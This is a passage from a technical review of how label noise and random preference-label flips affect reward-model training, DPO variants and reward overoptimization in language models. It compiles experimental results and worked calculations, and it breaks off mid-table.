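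Runs with a weak KL penalty performed best a quarter of the way through the first epoch. No model had seen a pair twice by then, so repeated passes over wrong labels cannot explain the decline. IPO was the least prone to overoptimization, and it generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. IPO gives every pair a finite target margin, so this result offers some indirect support for limiting margins, although IPO does so without changing any label.

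The 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues varied the label noise. For their smallest reward model and best-of-$n$ selection, the curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward with noiseless labels and 95.1% with Bradley-Terry noise. These percentages would be the same if noise had halved every gain, so they don't measure how much the noise reduced the reward. In the accompanying theory, the upper bound on the gain is the same for both kinds of labels, but the guaranteed gain depends on the noise level.

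### Moving along the curve and lowering it

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reinforcement-learning runs, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A restraint that works only in this way limits how far the policy moves without changing the gold reward at each distance.

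The best-of-$n$ formula can show when such a restraint helps. The next table uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, which are illustrative, not measured. In the last column, $a$ drops to 0.8, on the assumption that noisy labels have made the learned reward worse.

| Distance $d$ | Gold reward, $a = 1$ | Gold reward, $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
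| 8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

With $a = 1$, the peak is at $d = 5$. A policy at $d = 8$ is well past the peak and scores 1.6. Pulling it back to 6 raises its score to 2.4. The same kind of restraint harms a policy that hasn't reached the peak, since pulling one back from 4 to 3 lowers its score from 2.4 to 2.1.

Now suppose noise moves the policy from $d = 8$ to $d = 6$ but also lowers $a$ to 0.8. The policy then scores 1.2, down from 1.6, and no other distance would give it a score above 1.6. Less damage can still cancel the benefit. At $d = 6$, the gain is gone once $a$ falls below 0.87, or once $b$ rises above 0.122 with $a$ unchanged. A developer who keeps the clean labels and stops at $d = 5$ gets 2.5, which is more than the policy can score with noise in any of these cases.

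The distances in the table are unrealistically large for best-of-$n$. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a $d$ of only about 3.2, and reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion. But setting $b = 0.25$ divides the distances and rewards in the table by 2.5, which brings them within the measured range without changing any of the comparisons.

Label noise should lower $a$ because it lowers $\rho$, the correlation between the learned reward and true quality. If true quality and the error in the learned reward are independent and normally distributed, selecting responses by the learned reward yields $\rho$ times the improvement of selecting by true quality.

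Under these assumptions, stronger selection would never reduce true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute most of $b$ to a different kind of error, which arises when optimization leads to responses unlike those in the training data and the learned reward no longer tracks quality. For example, if the training data contain only answers for which longer is better, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

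Wrong labels could also worsen overoptimization by teaching the reward model false patterns. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models memorize such patterns and that the policy then exploits them. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, are noisy. Such an estimate can show that wrong labels are common, but testing whether they worsen overoptimization requires an experiment that varies the noise.

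### Experiments that added noise

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) came across the link between label noise and reward overoptimization while building *AlpacaFarm*, a cheap simulation of human feedback. They made 13 simulated annotators by prompting three OpenAI models in different ways, then randomly flipped 25% of the resulting training labels to make the simulation as inconsistent as people are. A single human annotation disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time. The rate was 26% for the simulated pool without flips, 43% with them, and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt.

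With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued. The same happened with the simulated pool with flips, but the win rate kept rising with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. That comparison changes both the annotators and the flips, so the team also tested the two separately with best-of-$n$ selection. The win rate kept rising with more samples when there were no flips, whether the labels came from one prompt or from all 13 annotators. Adding flips to the single prompt's labels seemed to be enough to cause overoptimization, and the effect was strongest with both flips and the full pool. The team chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced overoptimization.

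The runs without flips may have ended too soon to show a decline. Best-of-1,024, the paper's standard setting, corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.4. If $a/2b$ is larger than that, the decline starts beyond the range the runs covered, and flips that lower $a$ or raise $b$ can bring it within that range. This explanation also fits the results of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who saw a decline with error-free labels.

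People then judged some of the trained models against Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Training used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Source of the preference labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the model before PPO) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with 25% flips | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Reinforcement learning with the flipped labels produced no improvement that people could see. The flips don't explain all of the seven-point gap to the GPT-4 labels, because the annotators differ too. The human labels in the last row were far less consistent than GPT-4's, yet they produced the best model. This is probably because the human labellers and judges shared preferences that GPT-4 did not, and a model can learn shared preferences even from labels with many random errors.

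Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, recreated the gold-model experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true scores. The main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained for five epochs on 46,000 pairs, with either correct labels or 25% of them wrong. In an appendix, the team explains that it deliberately used the noisy labels when reproducing the earlier curves with best-of-$n$, because overoptimization was hard to observe without them, even with 12,500 responses per prompt.

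To prevent overoptimization, they trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores, using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-$n$ selection, the average prevented overoptimization when the labels were correct but not when they were noisy. The other two rules prevented it in both cases. The five models also disagreed much more from the start when trained on noisy labels, so the noise had made their errors larger and more dependent on the seed.

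In the PPO runs with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to stop the decline, which lowered performance considerably. The two conservative rules needed only 0.01. Any regularizing effect the noise had was therefore far too weak to protect the policy from the reward model that the noise had damaged.

In the paper, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with correct labels and by about 75% with noisy ones. These gains don't show that noise more than doubled the problem, because a percentage gain depends on the score it starts from, and noise had probably lowered that score. Measured by win rate against the single models, the rule with the disagreement penalty did almost equally well with correct and noisy labels: 57.2% and 58.2% with best-of-$n$, and 60.2% and 63.0% with PPO, where the standard deviation is about three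 points.

Both experiments used uniform flips, simulated labels and models that are small by current standards, so the numbers may not carry over to human errors. But in both, the effect of the noise was the opposite of what the regularization argument predicts.

### Softening labels where data are thin

Another approach prevents overoptimization by deliberately changing labels, which at first sight resembles adding noise. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) begins with an example of three responses. Response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27% probability of winning that single comparison. If it does, minimizing the plain loss raises C's learned reward above A's without limit, and a policy that maximizes the learned reward always chooses C because of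 that one label.

Stopping training early partly fixes this. After a single gradient step from equal rewards, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In a typical dataset, A wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with B and loses its only comparison with C, which gives A a balance of 461, C a balance of 1, and B a balance of −462. A correctly ranks first, but after so little training the margins between rewards can still be far from correct.

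Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) tries to keep this protection while training continues. Every comparison $i$ starts with its ordinary label, $y_i = 1$ if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each epoch has two steps. The reward model first trains on the current labels. Then every label moves part of the way towards the probability that the model now assigns to the first response:

$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,y_i + \lambda\,\sigma(m_i)$$

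Here $m_i$ is the model's margin for the first response over the second, and $\lambda$ sets how fast labels move. The paper's language-model experiments use $\lambda = 0.7$. At that value, if the model has learned nothing about a pair and its margin is still 0, the label drops from 1 to 0.65 after one epoch and 0.545 after two, and soon has almost no effect on training. If the model instead gives the labelled winner a probability of 90%, the label drops only to 0.93 after one epoch. If it gives the winner only 10%, the label falls to 0.37, and the comparison then favors the other response.

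A short calculation shows how this depends on the amount of data. Consider one pair by itself, with $n$ comparisons, of which a share $q$ favors the first response. In the limit of small steps, the margin grows in proportion to $n$ times the gap between the average label and the model's prediction, while the average label closes the same gap at its own speed. The two meet where

$$m = c\,n\,\big[q - \sigma(m)\big]$$

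and $c$ is the speed of learning from one comparison relative to the speed of the label updates. The same margin minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty of $m^2/(2cn)$. The penalty is heavy for a pair with one comparison and negligible for a pair with thousands.

Uniform smoothing and random flips do not depend on $n$ in this way. The table compares the methods on two separate pairs, each with a true margin of 1. The first pair has 1,000 comparisons, and the second has only one, in which the worse response won. A negative margin favors the worse response. IDS uses $c = 0.1$.

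| Method | Margin after 1,000 comparisons | Margin after one wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 1.00 | falls without limit |
| 10% of labels flipped once | 0.78 | falls without limit |
| Smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.78 | −2.20 |
| IDS | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Random flips are the worst of the four. They compress the margin that the data had established but do nothing to limit the one that rests on a single label, and they raise the chance that this label is wrong from 27% to 32%. Uniform smoothing does limit that margin, though the model still ranks the pair incorrectly with some confidence. IDS does better because it accounts for how many comparisons support a margin, which random flips do not. However, it also discounts lone labels that are right, as 73% of them are here.

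Zhu and colleagues reach the same contrast by a different argument, in which rewards move faster than labels for well-covered pairs and slower for rare ones. They also state a theorem that IDS erases all reward differences, including correct ones, if it runs until nothing changes. In their proof, contradictory labels on the same pair end up at mirror-image values. Under the update rule above, however, both labels move towards the same prediction, so a pair whose average label already matches the prediction keeps its reward difference. The theorem therefore probably overstates the loss under the rule as written.

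In the main language-model experiment, a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth, and human comparisons were relabelled by sampling from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Reward models trained with the plain loss began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the held-out loss under IDS kept falling. The team then ran PPO against the best checkpoint from each method. The true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with the plain loss but kept growing with IDS.

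The test was fair in one respect, because the plain reward model used early stopping. However, the KL penalty's weight β was fixed at a very small 0.001, and a larger β might have delayed the decline. The theory also applies only loosely to the experiment, because it guarantees accurate margins for well-covered pairs only if labels barely change throughout training, and $\lambda = 0.7$ replaces most of a label in one epoch. Relying this heavily on the model's own predictions could reinforce an early mistake. The team found that bad labels in some epochs could hurt the model, so they returned to the best checkpoint after each epoch to limit the damage.

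Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, apply related ideas to training without a separate reward model. They distinguish two mistakes that training can make when a response appears in few comparisons. A poor response may win by chance, and training then makes it more likely. Or a good response may lose by chance, and training then makes it less likely, even if the initial model was right to favor it. They construct small examples in which DPO makes each mistake with a probability of at least 10%, whatever the value of β. Staying close to the initial model does not solve the problem, because the harm can occur at a small divergence. Random label flips would make both mistakes more frequent.

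Their method, POWER-DL, has a part for each problem. Against poor responses that won by chance, POWER trains for a reward that is robust to errors in thinly covered regions. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy,

$$H_w(\pi) = -\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

which favors spreading probability over many responses and lets some count more than others through the weights $w(y)$. As there is no price on distance from the initial model, the policy can still learn from a well-covered response that the initial model rarely wrote.

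The dynamic labels (the DL in the name) protect good responses that lost a comparison by chance. During training, each label moves towards a "stationary" value, chosen so that the gradient fades for pairs that the data do not support well. The policy then keeps roughly the preference it inherited from the initial model for these pairs. IDS works on the same principle, since a label that has moved to the model's prediction no longer produces a gradient. A flipped label, by contrast, produces its largest gradient when the model is confidently right.

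On two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares answers, POWER-DL's largest leads over DPO were 13.0 points (AlpacaEval 2.0) and 11.5 points (Arena-Hard). POWER-DL also changes the training objective, so these gains can't be credited to its handling of labels alone. They do show that a model can improve substantially when training relies less on some labels, provided the method can identify which labels are unreliable.

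## Experiments that flip preference labels at random

Researchers test whether corruption itself helps by flipping preference labels at random while keeping the training method fixed. Most of them want to demonstrate a method that resists noise, but they also report results for plain DPO or ordinary reward models at several flip rates. Flips nearly always make these models worse. A few results at small flip rates show an improvement, and these matter because that is where a mild regularizer should help.

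### Uniform flips

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, for three epochs on human judgments of dialogue (HH) and of Reddit summaries (TL;DR), with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5 then compared each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with those of the supervised model that preference training started from. A win rate below 50% means preference training made the answers worse.

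Plain DPO's win rate fell by 5.0 to 8.5 points when 20% of the labels were flipped and by 15.6 to 19.4 points when 40% were flipped. The GPT-5 judge seems reliable here, since it gave DPO a win rate of 62.0% on 100 prompts from one of the 40% runs, and three human annotators gave it 62.6%.

The same team trained reward models on the flipped labels and used them to pick the best of 20 responses. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the win rate of the picked responses fell by 1.7 to 7.9 points, and at 40% it fell by 10.3 to 19.5 points. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the flips must have made the ranking worse.

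Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, also trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO for two epochs and had GPT-4 judge responses to 300 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the win rate on requests for help fell from 86.0% with no labels flipped to 83.5% with 20% flipped and 78.5% with 40% flipped. On summaries, it fell from 68.5% to 56.0% and then 46.5%.

A separate experiment used PPO to train a policy against a reward model whose training data had 30% of its preference labels flipped. This policy won 48.7% of its comparisons, while a policy trained against a reward model with no flipped labels won 74.3%. The policy trained with flipped labels also moved further from the reference model. A stronger KL penalty would have kept it closer, so the flips did not have the effect of a stronger KL penalty in this run.

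### Flips that follow a pattern

People make more labeling mistakes when two responses are close in quality, so Wang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with flips that fell mostly on pairs with similar reward scores. The change made little difference. For Qwen trained with DPO on HH, the win rate was 68.7% at an average flip rate of 20% and 56.4% at 40%, compared with 68.2% and 58.2% under uniform flips.

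The pattern of flips matters far more when it follows a visible feature of the text. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on HH with either random flips or flips chosen by response length, which made the labels favor shorter answers. At a flip rate of 10%, DPO's preference accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.3% with random flips and to 51.7% with length-dependent ones.

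Systematic label errors do so much damage because they add up to a false rule, whereas random errors partly cancel across similar pairs. Suppose the longer answer is better in 55% of pairs. Flipping a random tenth of all labels lowers the share that favor the longer answer to 54%. If the same number of flips falls only on pairs that the longer answer had won, the share drops to 45%, and the labels then favor the shorter answer in most pairs even though the longer one is usually better.

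Methods built for random noise can make this worse. DrDPO kept an accuracy of 64.2% with 20% random flips, but dropped to 49.2% with 20% length-dependent flips and 44.9% with 40%, which is worse than both guessing and plain DPO.

Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a randomly initialized formula based on length, perplexity and reward margin. They flipped the label of every pair to which the formula gave a flip probability above 0.8, so the flips affected only pairs of a certain kind. They trained Pythia-1B for one epoch on two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, and used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. HH_Golden is a version of HH in which the preferred responses are much better than the rejected ones and come from a different source.

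On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%, well below the untuned model's, although its preference accuracy was still 93.5%. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67.0% to 60.1% and 56.4% at flip rates of 10% and 20%, then rose to 64.7% and 64.4% at 30% and 40%. Over the same range, accuracy fell steadily from 68.2% to 51.9%, which is close to chance.

Flipping labels also hurts larger models. When the share of flipped labels in UltraFeedback rose from 20% to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 62.9% to 56.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.8% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B. The team did not run these two models without flips. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with and without flips, using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.1% with the original labels and 25.1% with 20% of them flipped.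 Three further runs on the original labels averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the drop is several times larger than the usual variation between runs.

### The experiments of 2024

These results extend a pattern that was already fairly clear in 2024. Gao and colleagues had measured how win rate changed across the whole range of flip rates for small T5 models trained with DPO. Raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

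With 45% of labels flipped, the trained model still beat the untuned one more than half of the time, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it lost more often than it won. The team compared random flips with errors concentrated in close comparisons and with errors from a reward model whose scores contained random noise. At the same flip rate, all three kinds of error did about the same harm. None of them is tied to a feature such as length, which probably explains why the result differs from Cho and colleagues'.

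Plain DPO also performed worse when labels were flipped in two papers that proposed noise-robust methods the same year. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate fell by 13.4 points in Liang and colleagues' summarization experiment, and its preference accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced DrDPO.

The table shows results for plain DPO and for reward models trained with the ordinary loss. The last three columns give the change in percentage points at each flip rate.

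| Study | Data and model | Measure | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | HH, Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate | 85.4 | – | −5.0 | −15.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | HH, Qwen-3-1.7B | Win rate | 75.4 | – | −7.2 | −17.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | TL;DR, Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate | 72.2 | – | −7.6 | −16.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | TL;DR, Qwen-3-1.7B | Win rate | 73.9 | – | −8.5 | −19.4 |
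| Zhang and colleagues | Requests for help, Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate | 86.0 | – | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Summaries, Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate | 68.5 | – | −12.5 | −22.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | Win rate | 67.0 | −6.9 | −10.7 | −2.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | Win rate | 87.0 | −53.0 | −57.1 | −60.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | TL;DR, Mistral-7B | Win rate | 63.0 | – | – | −13.4 |
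| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | Accuracy | 68.2 | −6.5 | −9.6 | −16.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | Accuracy | 98.9 | −5.4 | −15.4 | −40.3 |
| Cho and colleagues | HH, Pythia-2.8B, random flips | Accuracy | 63.3 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −6.3 |
| Cho and colleagues | HH, Pythia-2.8B, flips by length | Accuracy | 63.3 | −11.6 | −9.0 | −11.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HH, reward model | Accuracy | 68.1 | – | −1.6 | −8.1 |
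| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback, reward model | Accuracy | 72.6 | – | −5.3 | −10.0 |

### Small flip rates that beat zero

No entry in the table is positive, but some other methods in the same papers show gains. The next table lists the gains of more than half a point in win rate against a fixed opponent that Wang, Xu, Zhang and their colleagues report in their tables at a flip rate of 10% or 20%. CRM is Zhang and colleagues' own method, which trains two models side by side and uses each to select low-loss pairs for the other. None of these results has an error bar. The last column estimates the standard error of each gain from the number of test prompts alone (300 for CRM and 1,000 for the other methods), which leaves out variation between training runs.

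| Method, data and model | Flip rate | Without flips | With flips | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO, HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 10% | 70.5 | 81.2 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| rDPO, HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 10% | 77.3 | 82.8 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| IPO, HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 85.6 | 89.3 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| CRM (second model), requests for help, Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 87.0 | 90.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| CRM (second model), summaries, Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 64.5 | 67.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
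| FA-DPO, UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 10% | 66.9 | 68.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| rDPO, HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 88.0 | 89.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| cDPO, UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 10% | 66.7 | 67.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The two largest gains, for rDPO and ROPO, are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, but both methods scored poorly without flips. Plain DPO had an 87.0% win rate when trained on the same unflipped labels, higher than either method reached with flips. rDPO and ROPO are designed for data with some wrong labels. When almost no labels are wrong, rDPO corrects for errors that do not exist, and ROPO discards pairs that are probably fine. Adding flips makes the data more like what the methods were designed for, so part of the gain may just undo a loss that they caused.

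Chance may explain the rest. On HH_Golden, cDPO's win rate was 57.0% with 10% of labels flipped, 62.3% with 20%, 37.8% with 30% and 49.1% with 40%. Raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% is unlikely to improve a model by 11 points, so single runs in this experiment probably vary by about that much.

The two gains on UltraFeedback, for FA-DPO and cDPO, are also confounded by a difference in the training data. FA-DPO is Xu and colleagues' own method, which estimates a flip probability for each pair. Before adding flips, the team removed pairs whose two responses had similar quality scores, which left 42,400 of 61,100 pairs. The runs without flips used the full set, so the flipped runs started from a cleaner dataset.

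The two gains for CRM could easily be due to chance, and they appeared in only the second of its two models. With the same flips, the first model lost 0.5 points on requests for help and 3.0 on summaries.

The remaining gain, IPO on HH, is the best candidate for a real benefit because IPO makes no assumption about a flip rate. The gain is 2.5 times its standard error, but it is one of 48 comparisons that Wang and colleagues report between 20% flips and none, across 12 methods, two models and two datasets. The win rate fell in 43 of them, stayed the same in one and rose in four. If flips had no effect, the chance of at least one gain this large among 48 comparisons would still be roughly one in four. With the other model and the other dataset, 20% flips lowered IPO's win rate by 3.0 to 6.2 points. At 40% flips, all 48 win rates were lower than without flips.

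Changes in preference accuracy are similarly scattered. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. With 20% of labels flipped, a smoothed reward model gained 0.7 points and one trained with ROPO's loss gained 0.4, but neither result has error bars. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, flipping 10% of labels raised SimPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback by 0.1 points but lowered its win rate by 11.4 points.

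A more puzzling result is that an ordinary reward model trained on HH became more accurate on the reasoning pairs in RewardBench when labels were flipped. Its accuracy rose from 63.6% without flips to 70.3% with 20% flipped and 72.5% with 40%. HH consists of conversations, so the model's accuracy on reasoning may depend on incidental preferences for certain lengths or styles, and flips could weaken a preference that leads to wrong choices on those pairs. Accuracy on the whole benchmark, however, fell from 66.5% to 65.8% with 20% flipped and 64.4% with 40%. With Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, flipping 20% of labels cut accuracy on the reasoning pairs from 83.6% to 63.2%.

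The same paper contains an apparent gain at 40% flips that is probably a misprint. DPO's results on harmlessness prompts, which the first table leaves out, are 65% wins, 12% ties and 23% losses without flips, and 61% wins, 30% ties and 9% losses with 40% flips. With ties counted as half a win, the win rate rises from 71.0% to 76.0%. If the ties and losses were swapped in the row for 40% flips, the win rate fell to 65.5%, in line with the rest of the table.

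### Why the damage varies

Flipping 20% of labels lowers DPO's win rate by anywhere from 1.5 points, on Zhang and colleagues' harmlessness prompts, to 57.1 points, on HH_Golden. Part of this spread comes from errors already present in human labels, which Gao and colleagues' artificial labels lack. If 11% of labels are already wrong at random, flipping another 20% makes 26.6% wrong, and flipping 40% makes 42.2% wrong. Existing errors bring training closer to the error rate at which performance falls steeply, but they also lower the starting score, which leaves it less room to fall. On RewardBench, 20% flips lowered the score of the reward model trained on Skywork-Reward by 14.4 points and that of the model trained on HH by only 0.8. Skywork-Reward is also about half the size of HH, which may account for some of that difference.

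Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse of adding flips. They kept only the half of HH that was easiest for a reward model to fit, trained a new reward model on it, and optimized a policy against the new model. On helpfulness prompts, this policy had 40.7% wins and 21.6% losses, compared with 32.0% and 25.0% for a policy based on the full dataset. The improvement suggests that the errors in HH were not a useful restraint, since the removed pairs were the most likely to be mislabelled. The evidence is indirect, because the selection also removed difficult pairs.

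The quality gap within pairs is another cause. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the preferred responses matters most for the trained model. A flip labels the worse response as preferred, which does little harm when the two responses are nearly equal but teaches the model to write bad responses when one is much worse. This fits the heavy losses on HH_Golden.

The quality gap between preferred and rejected responses may also explain why DPO did so well on UltraFeedback with 40% flips. Those responses come from various large language models, most of which write better than Pythia-1B, so even the worse response may have been a decent example. But the gap cannot fully explain the result on HH_Golden. Flipping a tenth of the labels lowers the average quality of the preferred responses by only a tenth of the gap, which seems too little to explain a loss of 53 points.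 Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting when preferred and rejected responses come from distinct sources. The way they chose the flips may have contributed, since a model can learn to imitate the rejected style for a whole class of prompts.

More training gives a model more opportunity to fit wrong labels. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both trained Llama-3.2-3B on HH with DPO. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the score by 15.6 points in the first study and 7.5 in the second. The first study trained for three epochs instead of two, with a learning rate about eight times higher. The judges, test prompts and batch sizes also differed, so the comparison is only a hint that more training makes flipped labels more harmful. A clean test would vary both the flip rate and the number of epochs, which none of these experiments did.

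### What theory allows at low flip rates

A simple model reproduces the shape of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. It represents each pair by $d$ features of the difference between the better and worse responses. Across pairs, this difference has mean $\mu$ and varies randomly with standard deviation $s$ in each feature. A linear reward model starts with zero weights and takes one training step, so its weights become proportional to the average labelled difference over $n$ pairs.

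Flips multiply the useful part of that average by $1-2\varepsilon$ and leave the random part about as large as before. When $d$ is large, the share of new pairs that the model ranks correctly is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{c}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}}}\right), \qquad a=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{s}, \qquad c=\frac{d}{n\,a^2}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $a$ measures how clearly the features separate good responses from bad ones, and $c$ measures how scarce the data are. With $a=1$, accuracy (in %) depends on the flip rate as follows.

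| Data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs per feature ($c=0.1$) | 83.0 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| One pair per feature ($c=1$) | 76.0 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 50.0 |

With plentiful data, the first ten points of noise lower accuracy by 0.6 points and the last ten lower it by 20.4. With scarce data, the loss is noticeable from the start. Dataset size is therefore another reason studies can disagree about small flip rates. With a large dataset, a 10% flip rate should look harmless even if the noise has no regularizing effect. In this model, accuracy falls with every increase in $\varepsilon$ up to one half.

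Im and Li's bounds for a finite number of training steps lead to a similar conclusion under more general assumptions, which allow for both mistaken labels and labels that reflect uncertainty. How fast the guaranteed performance declines as noise increases depends on the distribution of the preference data and the number of samples.

Such a guarantee limits how badly a model can do. Actual performance may still stay the same or improve when the limit loosens, so the bounds do not rule out a small benefit at a low flip rate, but they do not explain how one would arise. Any benefit would have to come from something that an analysis of ranking new pairs leaves out. For example, a policy that has moved too far from its reference model can write worse text while still ranking pairs well.

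## Label smoothing and partial label reversal: effects on accuracy and on generated text

Label smoothing also allows for wrong labels without altering the data, and it does so to the same degree for every pair. Two methods from 2026, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, weaken or reverse labels mainly on pairs that the model ranks the other way. Compared with plain DPO, these methods produced text that a judge preferred, but their models ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly. We would expect this combination if noisy labels were useful regularization, so it matters what caused the gain in the judge's ratings.

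### How PLC-DPO reverses labels

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, allow for three possibilities: a label may be clean, flipped or attached to a tie. The DPO margin $m$ determines how much weight each possibility gets. The method first standardizes the margin, using a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of recent margins, so that $z = (m-\mu)/s$. It then computes three scores:

$$a_{\text{clean}} = \log\pi_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_d}, \qquad a_{\text{flip}} = \log\pi_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_d}, \qquad a_{\text{tie}} = \log\pi_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_t}$$

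The $\pi$ terms are fixed starting weights, and $\tau_d$ and $\tau_t$ control how strongly the margin changes them. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives weights $q$ that add up to one. These weights mix the ordinary loss, the loss for the reversed label and a loss that is smallest at a margin of zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}} = q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m) + q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m) + q_{\text{tie}}\log(1+e^{|m|})$$

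The final loss is $(1-w)\,\ell(m) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}$. The share $w$ grows with the largest of the three weights, so a pair with no clear verdict is treated almost as in DPO. In the main experiments, $w$ is zero for the first 7% of training and can later reach 0.85.

Subtracting the mean gives a pair with a small positive margin a negative $z$ if most pairs have large positive margins. PLC-DPO may then treat that pair's label as flipped even though the model agrees with the label.

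### How RW-DPO weakens labels

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair its own reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

$$-\log\big[w_i\,\sigma(m_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\big] + P(w_i)$$

With $w_i = 1$ and no penalty, this is the DPO loss. A weight of 1/2 removes the pair's influence, and a weight of 0 reverses its label. The first term is the likelihood of a noisy label, where each pair has its own flip rate, $1-w_i$. Optimizing this term alone would set the weight of every contradicted pair to 0. The penalty $P$ prevents this because lowering $w_i$ slightly below 1 increases the penalty by more than it improves the first term. The penalty levels off as $w_i$ falls further, so it remains finite for a full reversal.

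RW-DPO divides margins by a robust estimate of their spread but does not subtract the mean. At the setting used in the main language-model runs, a pair keeps its full weight unless its margin is more than 0.85 standard deviations below zero. Every weight also stays above 1/2, so RW-DPO weakened labels in those runs but never reversed one.

The next table shows how strongly training pulls a pair towards its label, relative to the usual pull, while the pair's unstandardized margin is close to zero. A negative number means training pushes the pair away from its label. The PLC-DPO column assumes starting weights of 80% clean, 10% flipped and 10% tied, because Cho and colleagues do not list theirs. It also leaves out the small effect of the tie loss.

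| Standardized margin | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% |
| 0 | 81% | 100% |
| −1 | 0% | 80% |
| −2 | −67% | 27% |

### Text and accuracy move in opposite directions

Luo and colleagues compared both methods with DPO, cDPO and rDPO by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They trained for two epochs with three random seeds and told cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. A reward model then compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on unflipped labels. These are the win rates (in %), where 50 means equally good:

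| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
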